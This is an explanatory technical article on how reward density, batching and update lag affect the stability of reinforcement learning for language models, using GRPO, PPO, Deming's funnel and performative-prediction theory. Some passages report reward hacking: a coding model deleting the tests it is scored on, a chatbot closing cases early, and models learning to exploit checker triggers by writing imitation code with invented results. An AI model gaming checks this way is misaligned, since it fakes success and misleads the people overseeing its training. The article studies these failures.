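# Per-episode versus batched reward signals and the stability of learned behavior

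## What a feedback schedule is and how stability is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for how well it did, and then changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A feedback schedule determines how much behavior each score covers, how many scores go into one change, and how much the system has changed between acting and learning from the scores. Schedules matter because scores are noisy. A system that changes after every score can end up responding to chance variation, while one that waits to average a thousand scores may keep repeating a mistake that was already clear from the first twenty.

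*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, starts with the example of a thermostat learning to control a room's temperature. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, it learns to heat a cold room and leave a warm one alone because doing so earns more reward. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and training repeatedly changes the policy.

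The same loop trains chatbots. In a chatbot that answers support questions for an internet provider, the policy is a language model. It uses the customer's question and the text written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An episode is one question and its complete answer. If the chatbot also takes actions, such as running a line test and then resetting the customer's router, the episode includes every step until the case closes. The reward is the episode's numerical score. An update is one change to the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities, and a batch is the set of episodes used for that update.

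Having a person score every response would be slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training then uses the reward model's scores in place of human judgment, and Lambert calls these scores a proxy objective. For questions with a checkable answer, a program can award 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so no reward model is needed. Both methods usually score the whole response, whereas reinforcement learning in games and robotics often gives a reward at every step.

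### Density, pooling and lag

"Per-episode versus batched" covers three separate choices, and the support chatbot could be set up either way on each.

| Choice | What it fixes | One setting | A contrasting setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | How finely reward is divided within an episode | One score when the case closes: is the customer back online? | A score for each step: the diagnosis, the line test, the instructions |
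| Pooling | How many episodes' feedback goes into one average before the policy changes once | An update after every rated case | One update per 1,000 rated cases |
| Lag | How many updates the policy has undergone between producing an episode and learning from it | The rating feeds the very next update | The rating feeds an update 50 updates later |

These settings can be chosen independently. The provider could update immediately on a single verdict at the end of a case, or score every step of a thousand cases and make one update from the average. Dense reward therefore does not mean frequent updating. If an experiment switches from final scores to step scores and also changes its batch size, it can't show which change made the difference.

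The usual terms for reward density are outcome reward, one score given at the end of an episode, and process reward, a score for each step or turn. A process reward model learns from labels at the end of each reasoning step, typically −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. Lambert points out that such a label concerns the step itself, which may be correct without helping to reach the answer. For example, telling a customer to check the power cable is a correct step even when the fault is out in the street. The term "outcome reward model" can mislead because, in the usage Lambert follows, such a model outputs a probability of correctness at every word, even though it learns only from whether the final answer was right.

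Lag has several sources. Many training programs make more than one update from the same batch before they collect fresh episodes, and Lambert gives one to four of these inner updates as common practice. The first inner update uses answers that the current policy wrote, but by the fourth, the policy is three updates ahead of the one that wrote them. Large systems add more lag by generating answers and training at the same time on separate processors, because otherwise most of the hardware would sit idle until the slowest answer in the batch was finished. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, model this as a copy of the policy that writes all the answers and is synced to the trained version only after a set number of updates. If it is synced every eight updates, the lag climbs from 0 to 7, drops back to 0, and averages 3.5.

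Song and colleagues stress that how far the policy has moved depends on the learning rate, the size of each step, as well as the number of updates. Seven small updates may therefore move it less than one large one. A product in public use also has a release interval, the time between successive versions that users receive. Ratings that customers give to this month's chatbot may end up training a model that is already many updates ahead.

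### From a score to a change in the policy

Most of the methods that matter here are policy-gradient methods. In its basic form, with one batch of *B* episodes, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t} A_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π for the policy they define. The word at position *t* of answer *i* is *a*, and *s* is the text before it. The gradient term (the part with ∇) is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make this word more likely. The advantage *A* measures how much better the word turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the word more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. The learning rate α scales the step.

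Each scheduling choice affects this formula. Density determines whether *A* varies from word to word or stays the same throughout an answer. Pooling, at its simplest, sets the size of *B*. Lag is harder to see because it violates the formula's assumption that the policy π wrote the answers. After a few updates, the answers come from an older version of the policy.

The average over *B* answers only estimates the best direction, and the estimate is noisy when the sample is small. Lambert adds that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse, since the scores are then 0s and 1s instead of closely clustered values. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. Suppose nearly every answer scores about 0.9. Without a baseline, the update pushes up the probability of whichever answers were sampled, including mediocre ones, and these pushes cancel only over many batches.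 With the average subtracted, only the differences between answers remain. Subtracting the baseline does not change the update on average, because the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to one, so an equal push on every word, weighted by its probability, adds up to zero.

Methods differ mostly in where they get the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most of the language-model experiments on feedback schedules use, takes it from the model's other answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method as a cheaper alternative to training a second large model, a value function, to predict the expected reward at each word. For each question the current policy writes a group of *G* answers, each answer *i* receives a reward *r*, and its advantage is

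$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group differ.

Suppose the chatbot writes eight answers to a customer whose router shows a red light, and a checker marks two of them correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. Programs that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, get +1.62 and −0.54. The positive values push the chatbot toward the correct answers, the negative values push it away from the incorrect ones, and all eight sum to zero.

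GRPO then applies the answer's advantage to every word in it. Each word of a correct answer gets +1.73, including a pointless apology at the start, and each word of an incorrect answer gets −0.58, including a sound diagnosis followed by the wrong instruction that made the answer incorrect. *VeriGate* (2026) criticizes GRPO mainly for giving every step the same advantage instead of assigning credit to particular steps.

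Dividing by the standard deviation reinforces rare successes most strongly. With four correct answers out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1, but with one correct, the lone success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. This helps if the success was real and does harm if the checker made a mistake. Lambert describes a dispute over whether to keep the division. Dropping it removes a bias toward questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, but it also gives less weight to hard questions where one lucky attempt may carry the most information. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops it, citing recent practice, so two correct answers out of eight give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. When all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a limitation of GRPO that occurs when tasks are too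 easy or too hard, or when the policy's answers have become too much alike.

GRPO can also use process rewards. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a process reward model scores every step of every answer. The method normalizes these scores across the group and gives each word the sum of the normalized scores from its step onward. Suppose an answer has three steps with normalized scores of +1, +0.5 and −2. Words in the first step then get −0.5, words in the second −1.5 and words in the third −2. Training still discourages the first step despite its good score, though less strongly than the later steps. So even with step-level scoring, the signal for a step also depends on the steps after it.

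GRPO pools feedback at two levels. It compares answers to the same question within a group, then averages over the questions in a batch. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question with a training batch of 1,024, and made a single update after each round of sampling.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO derives. PPO multiplies each word's advantage by the word's probability under the policy now in training, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes any further gain once this ratio has moved past a margin, commonly 20 percent, in the direction the advantage favors. For example, if a word with a positive advantage started at a probability of 10 percent, raising it above 12 percent brings no further gain.

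*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that takes little compute. A trust region limits how far the policy may move from the version that produced the data. GRPO also uses clipping. This matters for schedules because clipping cannot limit the first inner update from a fresh batch, however large, since the ratio is then exactly 1 for every word. The original form of GRPO also penalizes drift from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, though Lambert reports that many projects on reasoning models now switch this penalty off.

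### What instability looks like, and how to measure it

Overcorrection is a change larger than the evidence warrants, which later feedback reverses. For example, the chatbot starts replying in one line after three customers in a row complain about long answers, then returns to longer answers after customers complain about missing instructions. Jitter is change from one update to the next that brings no improvement. For example, the chatbot opens with an apology after one update and with a question after the next, but solves the same share of cases.

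In reward hacking, also called reward chasing, the measured reward rises without any improvement in the result it stands for. Calvin University's course slides *Training Pipeline* give the example of a coding model that is rewarded for passing tests and deletes the tests. A support chatbot could do much the same by closing cases early, if closed cases count as solved. Collapse is a sudden, severe drop in performance during training.

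Detecting either overcorrection or jitter requires measuring how much the policy changes per update. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. Lambert approximates it as half the average squared difference between the new and old log-probabilities of the words in the batch. Schulman and colleagues report a divergence of about 0.02 after the first round of PPO training on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. By the same approximation, that corresponds to a shift of roughly 20 percent in the likelihood of a typical action. A second measure is the clip fraction, the share of words for which clipping takes effect. Research on game-playing agents uses a similar measure called policy churn, the share of situations in which the preferred action changes after an update.

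A researcher can't tell from these numbers alone whether a change is good or bad, because a large divergence may be the right response to the feedback. Diagnosing jitter also requires checking that performance stays flat while the policy changes. To identify overcorrection, the researcher has to track one behavior over several updates and see it swing away and then return.

Another measure of stability is the spread between repeated runs. Training involves chance at every stage, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds, the starting numbers for the program's random choices. If a schedule produces an excellent policy on one seed and a useless one on the next, its average score is a poor predictor of the next run. In the original PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues ran each variant on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds per task, on a scale where a random policy scores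 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with a 20 percent margin averaged 0.82. The same procedure with no clipping or penalty, making many updates from each batch, averaged −0.39. That average was negative because of a single task, a running robot known as half cheetah, on which training left the policy far worse than random. These results are good evidence that unrestrained reuse of a batch can ruin a policy, but weak evidence about how often it does, since the published figures are averages over 21 runs and three seeds per task are very few for judging spread.

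Reward hacking, by definition, does not show up in the training reward, so researchers test for it by comparing that reward with a held-out result, a measure of success that is not used in training. If the reward climbs while the held-out result stalls or falls, that is a warning sign. New questions scored by the same reward model will reveal a chatbot that has merely memorized its training questions, but not one that has learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, because those flaws also affect the new scores. For the support chatbot, a better check would be whether the customer's connection was still working a week later.

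Song and colleagues define collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the average reward on training answers, corroborated by accuracy on separate validation questions. They count a run as stable if it does not collapse within its training horizon, the number of updates for which it runs, so stability is always relative to that number. They found that lowering the learning rate sometimes stabilized an unstable configuration and sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a run can still fail after a long stretch of rising reward.

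## Calculation: when correcting after every result makes things worse

The simplest system that overcorrects has one adjustable number, the position of a funnel. In a demonstration that the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming made famous and credited to Lloyd Nelson, someone drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a target on a sheet of paper. The marble rolls and stops a random distance from the target. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) lists several ways to respond, including leaving the funnel alone and compensating for each miss. For example, if the marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target, the person compensates by moving the funnel 3 cm to the left.

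Compensating for each result doubles the variance (the average squared distance from the target). Let *x* be the funnel's distance from the correct position and *e* the marble's random roll, with variance σ². The marble stops at *x* + *e*, so the person moves the funnel by −(*x* + *e*), which puts it at −*e*. The next marble rolls by *e*′ and stops at *e*′ − *e*, so its error includes both its own roll and the previous one. The two rolls are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ².

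Olsen also describes two responses that never settle. Aiming each drop at the mirror image of the last landing point makes the marble swing from side to side ever more widely, and placing the funnel over the last landing point makes the marble wander off at random.

Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, define tampering as reacting to ordinary randomness as if it had a special cause. Their example is a conference-room thermostat that each new arrival adjusts based on how the room feels when they walk in. The Deming Institute gives the example of a manager who changes company policy after the latest employee satisfaction survey. A chatbot that changes its style after every customer rating would be doing much the same.

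### Correcting part of each error

Now suppose each move corrects only a fraction *a* of the error, called the gain. The funnel goes from *x* to (1 − *a*)*x* − *ae*. Once its movements have settled into a steady pattern, the variance *V* of its position must satisfy *V* = (1 − *a*)²*V* + *a*²σ², so *V* = σ²*a*/(2 − *a*). Adding the marble's own noise gives

$$\text{outcome variance} = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{a}{2-a}\right)=\frac{2}{2-a}\,\sigma^2$$

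With *a* = 1, the variance is 2σ², the same doubling as in the funnel. With *a* = 0.1, it is 1.05σ². As *a* approaches 2, the variance grows without limit because each correction overshoots by almost as much as the original error.

The term *a*/(2 − *a*) also appears in Lucas and Saccucci as the variance of an exponentially weighted average, in which each result has a fixed fraction less weight than the one after it. A funnel that corrects a tenth of each error therefore averages over many results, even though it moves after every one.

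Chip makers use this rule to adjust machines between production runs. Wang and He's *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating* gives the same variance formula and the same stable range, a gain between 0 and 2, and shows that the true gain depends on how strongly the process responds to adjustment. In one of its simulations, the controller is set for a response of 0.011 per unit of adjustment, but the actual response is 0.049. A nominal weight of 0.6 then acts as a gain of about 2.7, and the process becomes unstable. For a policy, the corresponding gain is the learning rate times the curvature, which measures how sharply performance falls off around the best setting, so a learning rate that is stable for one model can be unstable for another.

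Averaging also reduces the noise. If the person leaves the funnel in place for ten drops and then corrects for the full average error, the funnel's position has a variance of σ²/10, and the outcome variance is 1.10σ². The drawback of these cautious methods is that they adjust more slowly when the target moves.

| Rule | Outcome variance on a fixed target (noise = 1) | Results needed until less than a tenth of a real shift remains |
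|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | Never |
| Full correction after every result | 2.00 | 1 |
| Half of each error | 1.33 | 4 |
| 18 percent of each error | 1.10 | 12 |
| 10 percent of each error | 1.05 | 22 |
| Full correction after averaging ten results | 1.10 | 10 to 19, depending on when in the batch the target moves |

These recovery times ignore noise. Correcting 18 percent of each error and correcting fully after every ten results leave the same variance, but the gradual rule starts responding at once. The total squared error over the whole recovery is about 3 times the square of the shift for the gradual rule and about 8 times on average for the batch rule. So in this simple setting, waiting for a batch has no advantage over taking small steps.

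Correcting too cautiously increases the error even more when the target keeps moving. For a process that drifts by a constant amount δ per run, Wang and He report a permanent error of δ divided by the gain. If the drift is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, a gain of 0.1 leaves the process one standard deviation behind, with a mean squared error of about 2.05σ². That is slightly worse than the 2.01σ² from correcting fully every time. A gain of 0.3 reduces the mean squared error to about 1.29σ².

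Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects to treating the funnel as a general lesson. Deming's result is correct for a process that is already on target and stays there, but Macgregor points out that such processes are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. A policy in the middle of training is also usually far from its target, so the funnel is a better guide to the end of training, or to a deployed model that already works well, than to the beginning.

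### Why pooling resembles taking smaller steps

Let *g* be the change in the parameters that a single result suggests. One update on the average of *B* results, and *B* separate updates with a learning rate *B* times smaller, give

$$\theta+\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta+\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(\theta_i)$$

Each result has the same weight, α/*B*, in both kinds of update. The only difference is that the pooled update evaluates every suggestion at the starting parameters θ, while the separate updates evaluate each one at θ*ᵢ*, the parameters reached after the previous small steps. If the steps are small, θ and θ*ᵢ* are nearly equal. With ten results and a total gain of 0.1, the pooled update leaves 90 percent of an error uncorrected and the ten small ones leave 90.4 percent. With a total gain of 1, the pooled update removes the whole error,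 while the small ones leave 35 percent.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) notes that averaging divides each example's contribution by the batch size, and that trainers often compensate with the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the batch size. A researcher who raises the batch size from 1 to 100 without changing the learning rate also reduces the weight of each result to a hundredth of what it was. If training becomes steadier, the smaller weight may be the reason, and lowering the learning rate at batch size 1 might have worked as well.

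The equivalence breaks down in three ways. First, a large pooled step can overshoot. Suppose each of thirty results would justify a gain of 0.1. Applying them one at a time leaves about 4 percent of the original error. Pooling them under the linear rule gives a total gain of 3, so each update turns an error into one twice as large in the opposite direction. In nonlinear models, the right direction also changes along the way. For instance, the push to make a word more likely fades as its probability nears 1. Small steps can adjust to this change, but one large step can't. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) accordingly limits the linear rule to batches far below the noise scale, which is roughly the batch size at which the noise in the average is as large as the average itself.

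Optimizers that rescale each step also break the equivalence. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. When noise dominates, averaging *B* results makes the typical gradient √*B* times smaller, so Adam's division makes the useful part of the step √*B* times larger. The learning rate then has to rise by a factor of √*B*, instead of *B*, to match *B* single-result updates. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) points out that the usual theory of batch size assumes plain gradient descent, so its predictions may not hold for Adam.

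Even the square-root rule is unreliable. When the batch size grows from 1 to 1,024, the rule gives a learning rate 32 times higher, but *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that a factor of about 3 worked better for a small model learning to predict text. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) concludes that Adam has no universal exponent for scaling the learning rate with batch size, and *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) cites work in which the best learning rate first rises and then falls as batches grow. These results come mainly from pretraining, where the data do not depend on the model, but they still give good reason to distrust any comparison of batch sizes that did not tune the learning rate separately for each.

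The equivalence also assumes that the data stay the same, but in reinforcement learning they change as the policy changes. Ten answers pooled into one update all come from the same policy. If the policy is updated after each answer instead, the next answer comes from a slightly different policy, so early feedback affects which answers later feedback covers.

### Averaging removes noise but not bias

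Suppose the target on the sheet is printed 2 cm to the left of where it should be. Averaging a thousand drops will locate the center of the marbles very precisely, but the funnel will still end up aimed 2 cm too far to the left. If each measurement has a constant bias *b* as well as noise with variance σ², the average of *B* measurements has a mean squared error of *b*² + σ²/*B*. With a bias of half a standard deviation, this is 1.25σ² for one result, 0.35σ² for ten and 0.26σ² for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25σ² however many results are averaged.

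Errors in a reward can be of either kind. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of programs and models that mark answers right or wrong during training. Suppose a checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones, purely at random. Wrong answers then score 0.1 on average and right ones 0.8. Subtracting the group average removes the common 0.1, and what is left is a gap of 0.7 where a perfect checker would give 1. This gap is

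$$J = 1-(\text{false positive rate})-(\text{false negative rate})$$

As long as *J* is positive, the average update still points in the right direction. The signal is weaker, but pooling answers can make up for that. If the spread of scores stays about the same, a gap of 0.7 needs about twice as many answers (1/0.7² ≈ 2) for the same precision.

The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review partly support this. The language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after a checker reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, even though *J* was still 0.4 and the calculation predicts slow learning at worst. The formula describes the average direction of an update, but not how much noise a particular model can tolerate during training.

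A checker error that the policy can learn to trigger acts as a bias. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and planted faults in a correct checker. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and mostly went on reasoning correctly, but its accuracy leveled off early. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6 percent for this model, against 85.6 percent with the correct checker.

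Each training step in these experiments pooled 256 answers, which did not prevent the collapse. Egashira and colleagues did not set out to vary the batch size, so we can't tell from their runs whether pooling more or fewer answers would have changed how quickly the collapse came. Judging by the arithmetic, a larger batch would probably make the model pursue the wrong reward more steadily, because the false reward is part of the average.

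A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to the danger. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the initial false positive rate was very low. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage in these tasks tracked how often the policy initially used the trigger multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger earned. A trigger that worked only half the time was not worth learning. Wrongful rejections were less harmful. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then caught up.

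### Correcting an error that is already out of date

So far each correction has used the latest error. With lag, the correction responds to an error from several updates ago, which later updates may already have fixed. Without delay, a gain of 1 removes an error in a single step. With a delay of one update, even without noise, an error of 1 becomes 0, then −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on forever. The first correction fixes the error, but the second responds to the same error again and overshoots.

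If the correction uses the error from τ updates earlier, the error follows *x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − *ax*ₖ₋τ. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, prove that the largest stable gain is

$$a_{\max}=2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2\tau+1)}\right)$$

This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one update, 0.62 with two and 0.15 with ten. For long delays it is close to π/(2τ + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the maximum stable gain. In their simulation, a gain of 0.2 was harmless with no delay but made the system diverge quickly with a delay of ten. They found the same inverse relationship when they fitted a 12-parameter linear model to real data, and *At Stability's Edge* (2019) derives it for neural networks near a solution. Experiments on language models trained on older answers have measured the trade-off between lag and learning rate directly.

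Delay increases the outcome variance well before the system becomes unstable. With a gain of 0.5, the variance is 1.33σ² without delay and 1.60σ² with a delay of one update. With a gain of 0.9, it rises from 1.82σ² to 6.90σ².

Pooling can create lag if old results are used more than once. Suppose the person moves the funnel after every drop, each time by the full average error of the last ten drops. This is unstable, although it looks more careful than reacting to a single drop. If the error starts at a steady 1 unit, the first move corrects it. But the next nine averages still include drops from before that move, so the funnel keeps moving and is 2.2 units off on the other side after five moves. For a rolling average of ten, the largest stable gain is about 0.49. Averaging ten fresh results and then discarding them avoids this problem because the funnel stays still while the results come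 in.

One could instead wait for up-to-date feedback before each update. *DREAM* (Gürbüzbalaban, Rafı and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options when gradients are exact but late. Earlier work had shown that, in the worst case, a delay of τ rounds multiplies the number of rounds needed by about τ + 1. A method that waits for each gradient, and so updates only once every τ + 1 rounds, matches this limit up to a constant factor. Updating every round with late gradients is therefore not faster by itself. It can even be slower, because the standard forms of momentum, which carry part of each step into the next to speed up training, lose their advantage under any fixed delay. *DREAM* recovers this advantage with a redesigned method whose settings depend on the delay. However, its model contains no noise, so it does not capture how the extra gradients from continuing to update help average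 noise out.

### When each release changes the data

A model in public use also changes the preferences of the people who rate it. Suppose customers get used to a chatbot's style, so that they prefer answers of 4 sentences plus half the current length. If the chatbot now writes 4 sentences, they prefer 6. When a new version writes 6, they prefer 7, then 7.5 after the next release, and the length eventually settles at 8. The feedback strength, ε, is 0.5 in this example. If it is 0.9, the length settles at 40 sentences, and each release closes only a tenth of the remaining gap. If ε is 1 or more, the length never settles.

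Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, study how often to release a model in such conditions. Under greedy deployment, the developer updates the model on one data point and releases it immediately. Under lazy deployment, the developer makes many updates on data gathered under the current release before publishing the next. Both approach a stable point, meaning a model that is the best fit to the data its own release produces, provided that

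$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the error measure that training reduces. The constant β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. In the answer-length example, with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1. Beyond the threshold, even gradient descent with unlimited data can fail to converge.

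Which schedule is faster depends on the strength of the feedback. Under greedy deployment, the preferred length moves away as the chatbot approaches it, so a gain of *a* acts like *a*(1 − ε). At ε = 0.9, a gain of 0.1 is effectively 0.01, and raising the gain to compensate makes the updates noisier. Lazy deployment keeps the preference fixed while the ratings accumulate, so it can average out the noise and close the current gap in one release. When feedback is weak, the preference moves little under either schedule, and the lazy developer uses many data points to refine a fit that the next release will make outdated anyway.

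Mendler-Dünner and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. In a version of the one-number problem above, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. They also simulated a bank whose loan applicants alter their details to suit its credit-scoring model. With γ/β at about 0.01, greedy deployment was better at ε = 0.001 and lazy deployment was far better at ε = 100. The result at ε = 100 is well outside the range the theorems cover, and they chose the step sizes partly by trial, so it is evidence about that simulator more than evidence for a general rule.

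The schedules also need different amounts of data and different numbers of releases. Greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ data points, and as many releases, to bring the expected squared distance from the stable point down to δ. One lazy schedule, in which the data gathered per release grow with the square of the release number, needs about 1/√δ releases and slightly more than 1/δ^1.5 data points. For δ = 0.0001, ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs 10,000 data points and 10,000 releases, while the lazy schedule needs at least a million data points but only 100 releases. A company with plenty of ratings and expensive releases would usually prefer the lazy schedule.

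The effect of feedback also depends on its direction, while ε measures only its strength. In the answer-length example, feedback reinforces whatever the model does. Traffic forecasts do the opposite, because a forecast of a quick trip attracts drivers and slows the road. Suppose a trip normally takes 30 minutes, and each minute the forecast is below 30 adds 0.9 minutes to the actual trip, while each minute above 30 subtracts 0.9. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a trip of 39. Retraining fully on that result gives a forecast of 39, which keeps drivers away and produces a trip of 21.9, and later forecasts keep alternating between too low and too high. After ten releases the forecast is still 3.5 minutes off. Correcting a tenth of the error at each release leaves it 1.2 minutes off and never overshoots. So when feedback is self-defeating, frequent small releases can work better even if the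 feedback is strong, because a complete refit overcorrects.

Real users also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026) add this outside drift to the problem in *Partially Performative Prediction*. They prove that under lazy deployment, the average excess loss approaches zero as long as the drift gradually dies out. For greedy deployment, they can prove this only if the drift dies out faster than 1/*t*, where *t* counts releases. They do not know whether greedy deployment actually needs this stricter condition or whether a better proof could remove it. The choice of step sizes probably contributes to the difference. The greedy rule shrinks its steps over time, so late in training it can barely follow a moving target, while the lazy rule starts again with large steps after each release.

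A model can converge to a stable point and still serve users badly. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it, even if a different model would do better. Suppose a support chatbot handles billing disputes badly, and customers with disputes learn to phone instead. The remaining ratings are good because they come from people with simple questions. Retraining on those ratings will keep the chatbot as it is, whether the developer retrains after every rating or once a year.

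## Theorems: what is lost when rewards are summed or delayed

In the funnel demonstration, every miss comes from one setting and one random roll, so the person always knows what to adjust. This is harder to know when an episode has many steps. Suppose the support chatbot takes ten steps to handle a case and gets one score at the end. If the score is low, the fault may lie in the first question, the line test or the closing instructions. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each step contributed to the result.

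Suppose the chatbot chooses at random between two options at each of ten steps, and the better option adds one point to the final score. A total of 6 fits 210 combinations of good and bad steps. To learn about step 3, the developer could compare the average totals of cases that used each option there. The other nine steps make the totals vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, so it takes about 36 cases before the one-point difference is twice its standard error. If the developer instead treats the totals as equations, eleven cases with suitably varied choices are enough to solve for all ten differences. With a score at every step, a single case would show which option is better at each one.

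How much a coarse score impairs learning therefore depends partly on the algorithm and partly on how the steps combine. If the chatbot scores 1 only when all ten steps are right, random choices succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts, and a failure gives almost no information about which step caused it.

Many theorems measure this loss as regret, the total reward a learner gives up over all its episodes by not following the best policy from the start. If regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the average loss per episode to a tenth. Other theorems count the episodes a learner needs to find a policy within a small margin ε of the best. Neither kind of bound measures jitter. A chatbot that switches after every update between two openings tied for best has no regret, even if it seems erratic to customers.

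### Rating an episode in segments

A developer can also score an episode in parts. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides an episode of *H* steps into *m* equal segments and gives the learner one piece of feedback at the end of each. In one version the feedback is a thumbs up or down, and the chance of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* is the segment's total reward. A total of zero gets a thumbs up half the time, and a large positive total almost always gets one.

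The regret bound for their algorithm then contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r}{2m}\right)$$

where *r* is the largest reward a single step can earn. For an episode of 100 steps with *r* = 0.5, the factor falls from 72 billion with one rating to 12 with ten. The last column of the table compares the best possible episode with one that earns 10 percent less at every step.

| Segments | Steps in each | Factor in the regret bound | Chance of a thumbs up per segment: best episode, slightly worse episode |
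|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion | Both almost exactly 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 148 | 99.995%, 99.988% |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 99.3%, 98.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 92.4%, 90.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 62.2%, 61.1% |

With a single rating, both episodes get a thumbs up every time, so the learner can't tell them apart. It also can't distinguish between very bad episodes, because they always get a thumbs down. Shorter segments keep the totals in the range where the rating still varies with quality.

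Du and colleagues also prove that, on the hardest problems and over enough episodes, every algorithm faces nearly the same exponential factor. Their lower bound also contains a factor of √*m*, which grows as the segments get shorter. Together, the two factors suggest that shortening the segments stops helping once a segment's largest possible total is about 1. In this example, that means 50 segments of two steps.

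A small simulation tested this result with the same episode length and reward limit, using nine states, five actions and 30,000 episodes. Regret rose steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. The size of the effect depends on the assumption that raters hold every segment to a fixed standard. If raters instead gave a thumbs up only to segments that were better than usual, their ratings would stay informative for longer.

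In the second version, the feedback is the sum of the segment's rewards, and extra segments hardly help. The upper and lower bounds on regret both grow with √(*HK*) over *K* episodes and depend on *m* only through logarithms. More segments give the learner more sums, but each sum covers fewer steps. These effects cancel because the learner only has to predict the total for a whole episode. In a simulation with three states and 1,000 episodes, regret stayed almost constant when there were few segments and fell slightly when there were many. So the case for denser feedback is much stronger when people answer yes or no than when they can report an accurate total.

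### Converting totals into step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show how to recover step rewards from totals. They split a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with its total reward, into two halves. On the first half, they search a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. They then use this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and train on that half with any ordinary algorithm that learns from recorded step rewards. This is the equation-solving approach from the ten-step example, applied to noisy data and much larger problems.

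Their main theorem limits the error this introduces. Let *J*(π) be the true average total reward of a policy π, and *Ĵ*(π) the value that the fitted step rewards predict. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

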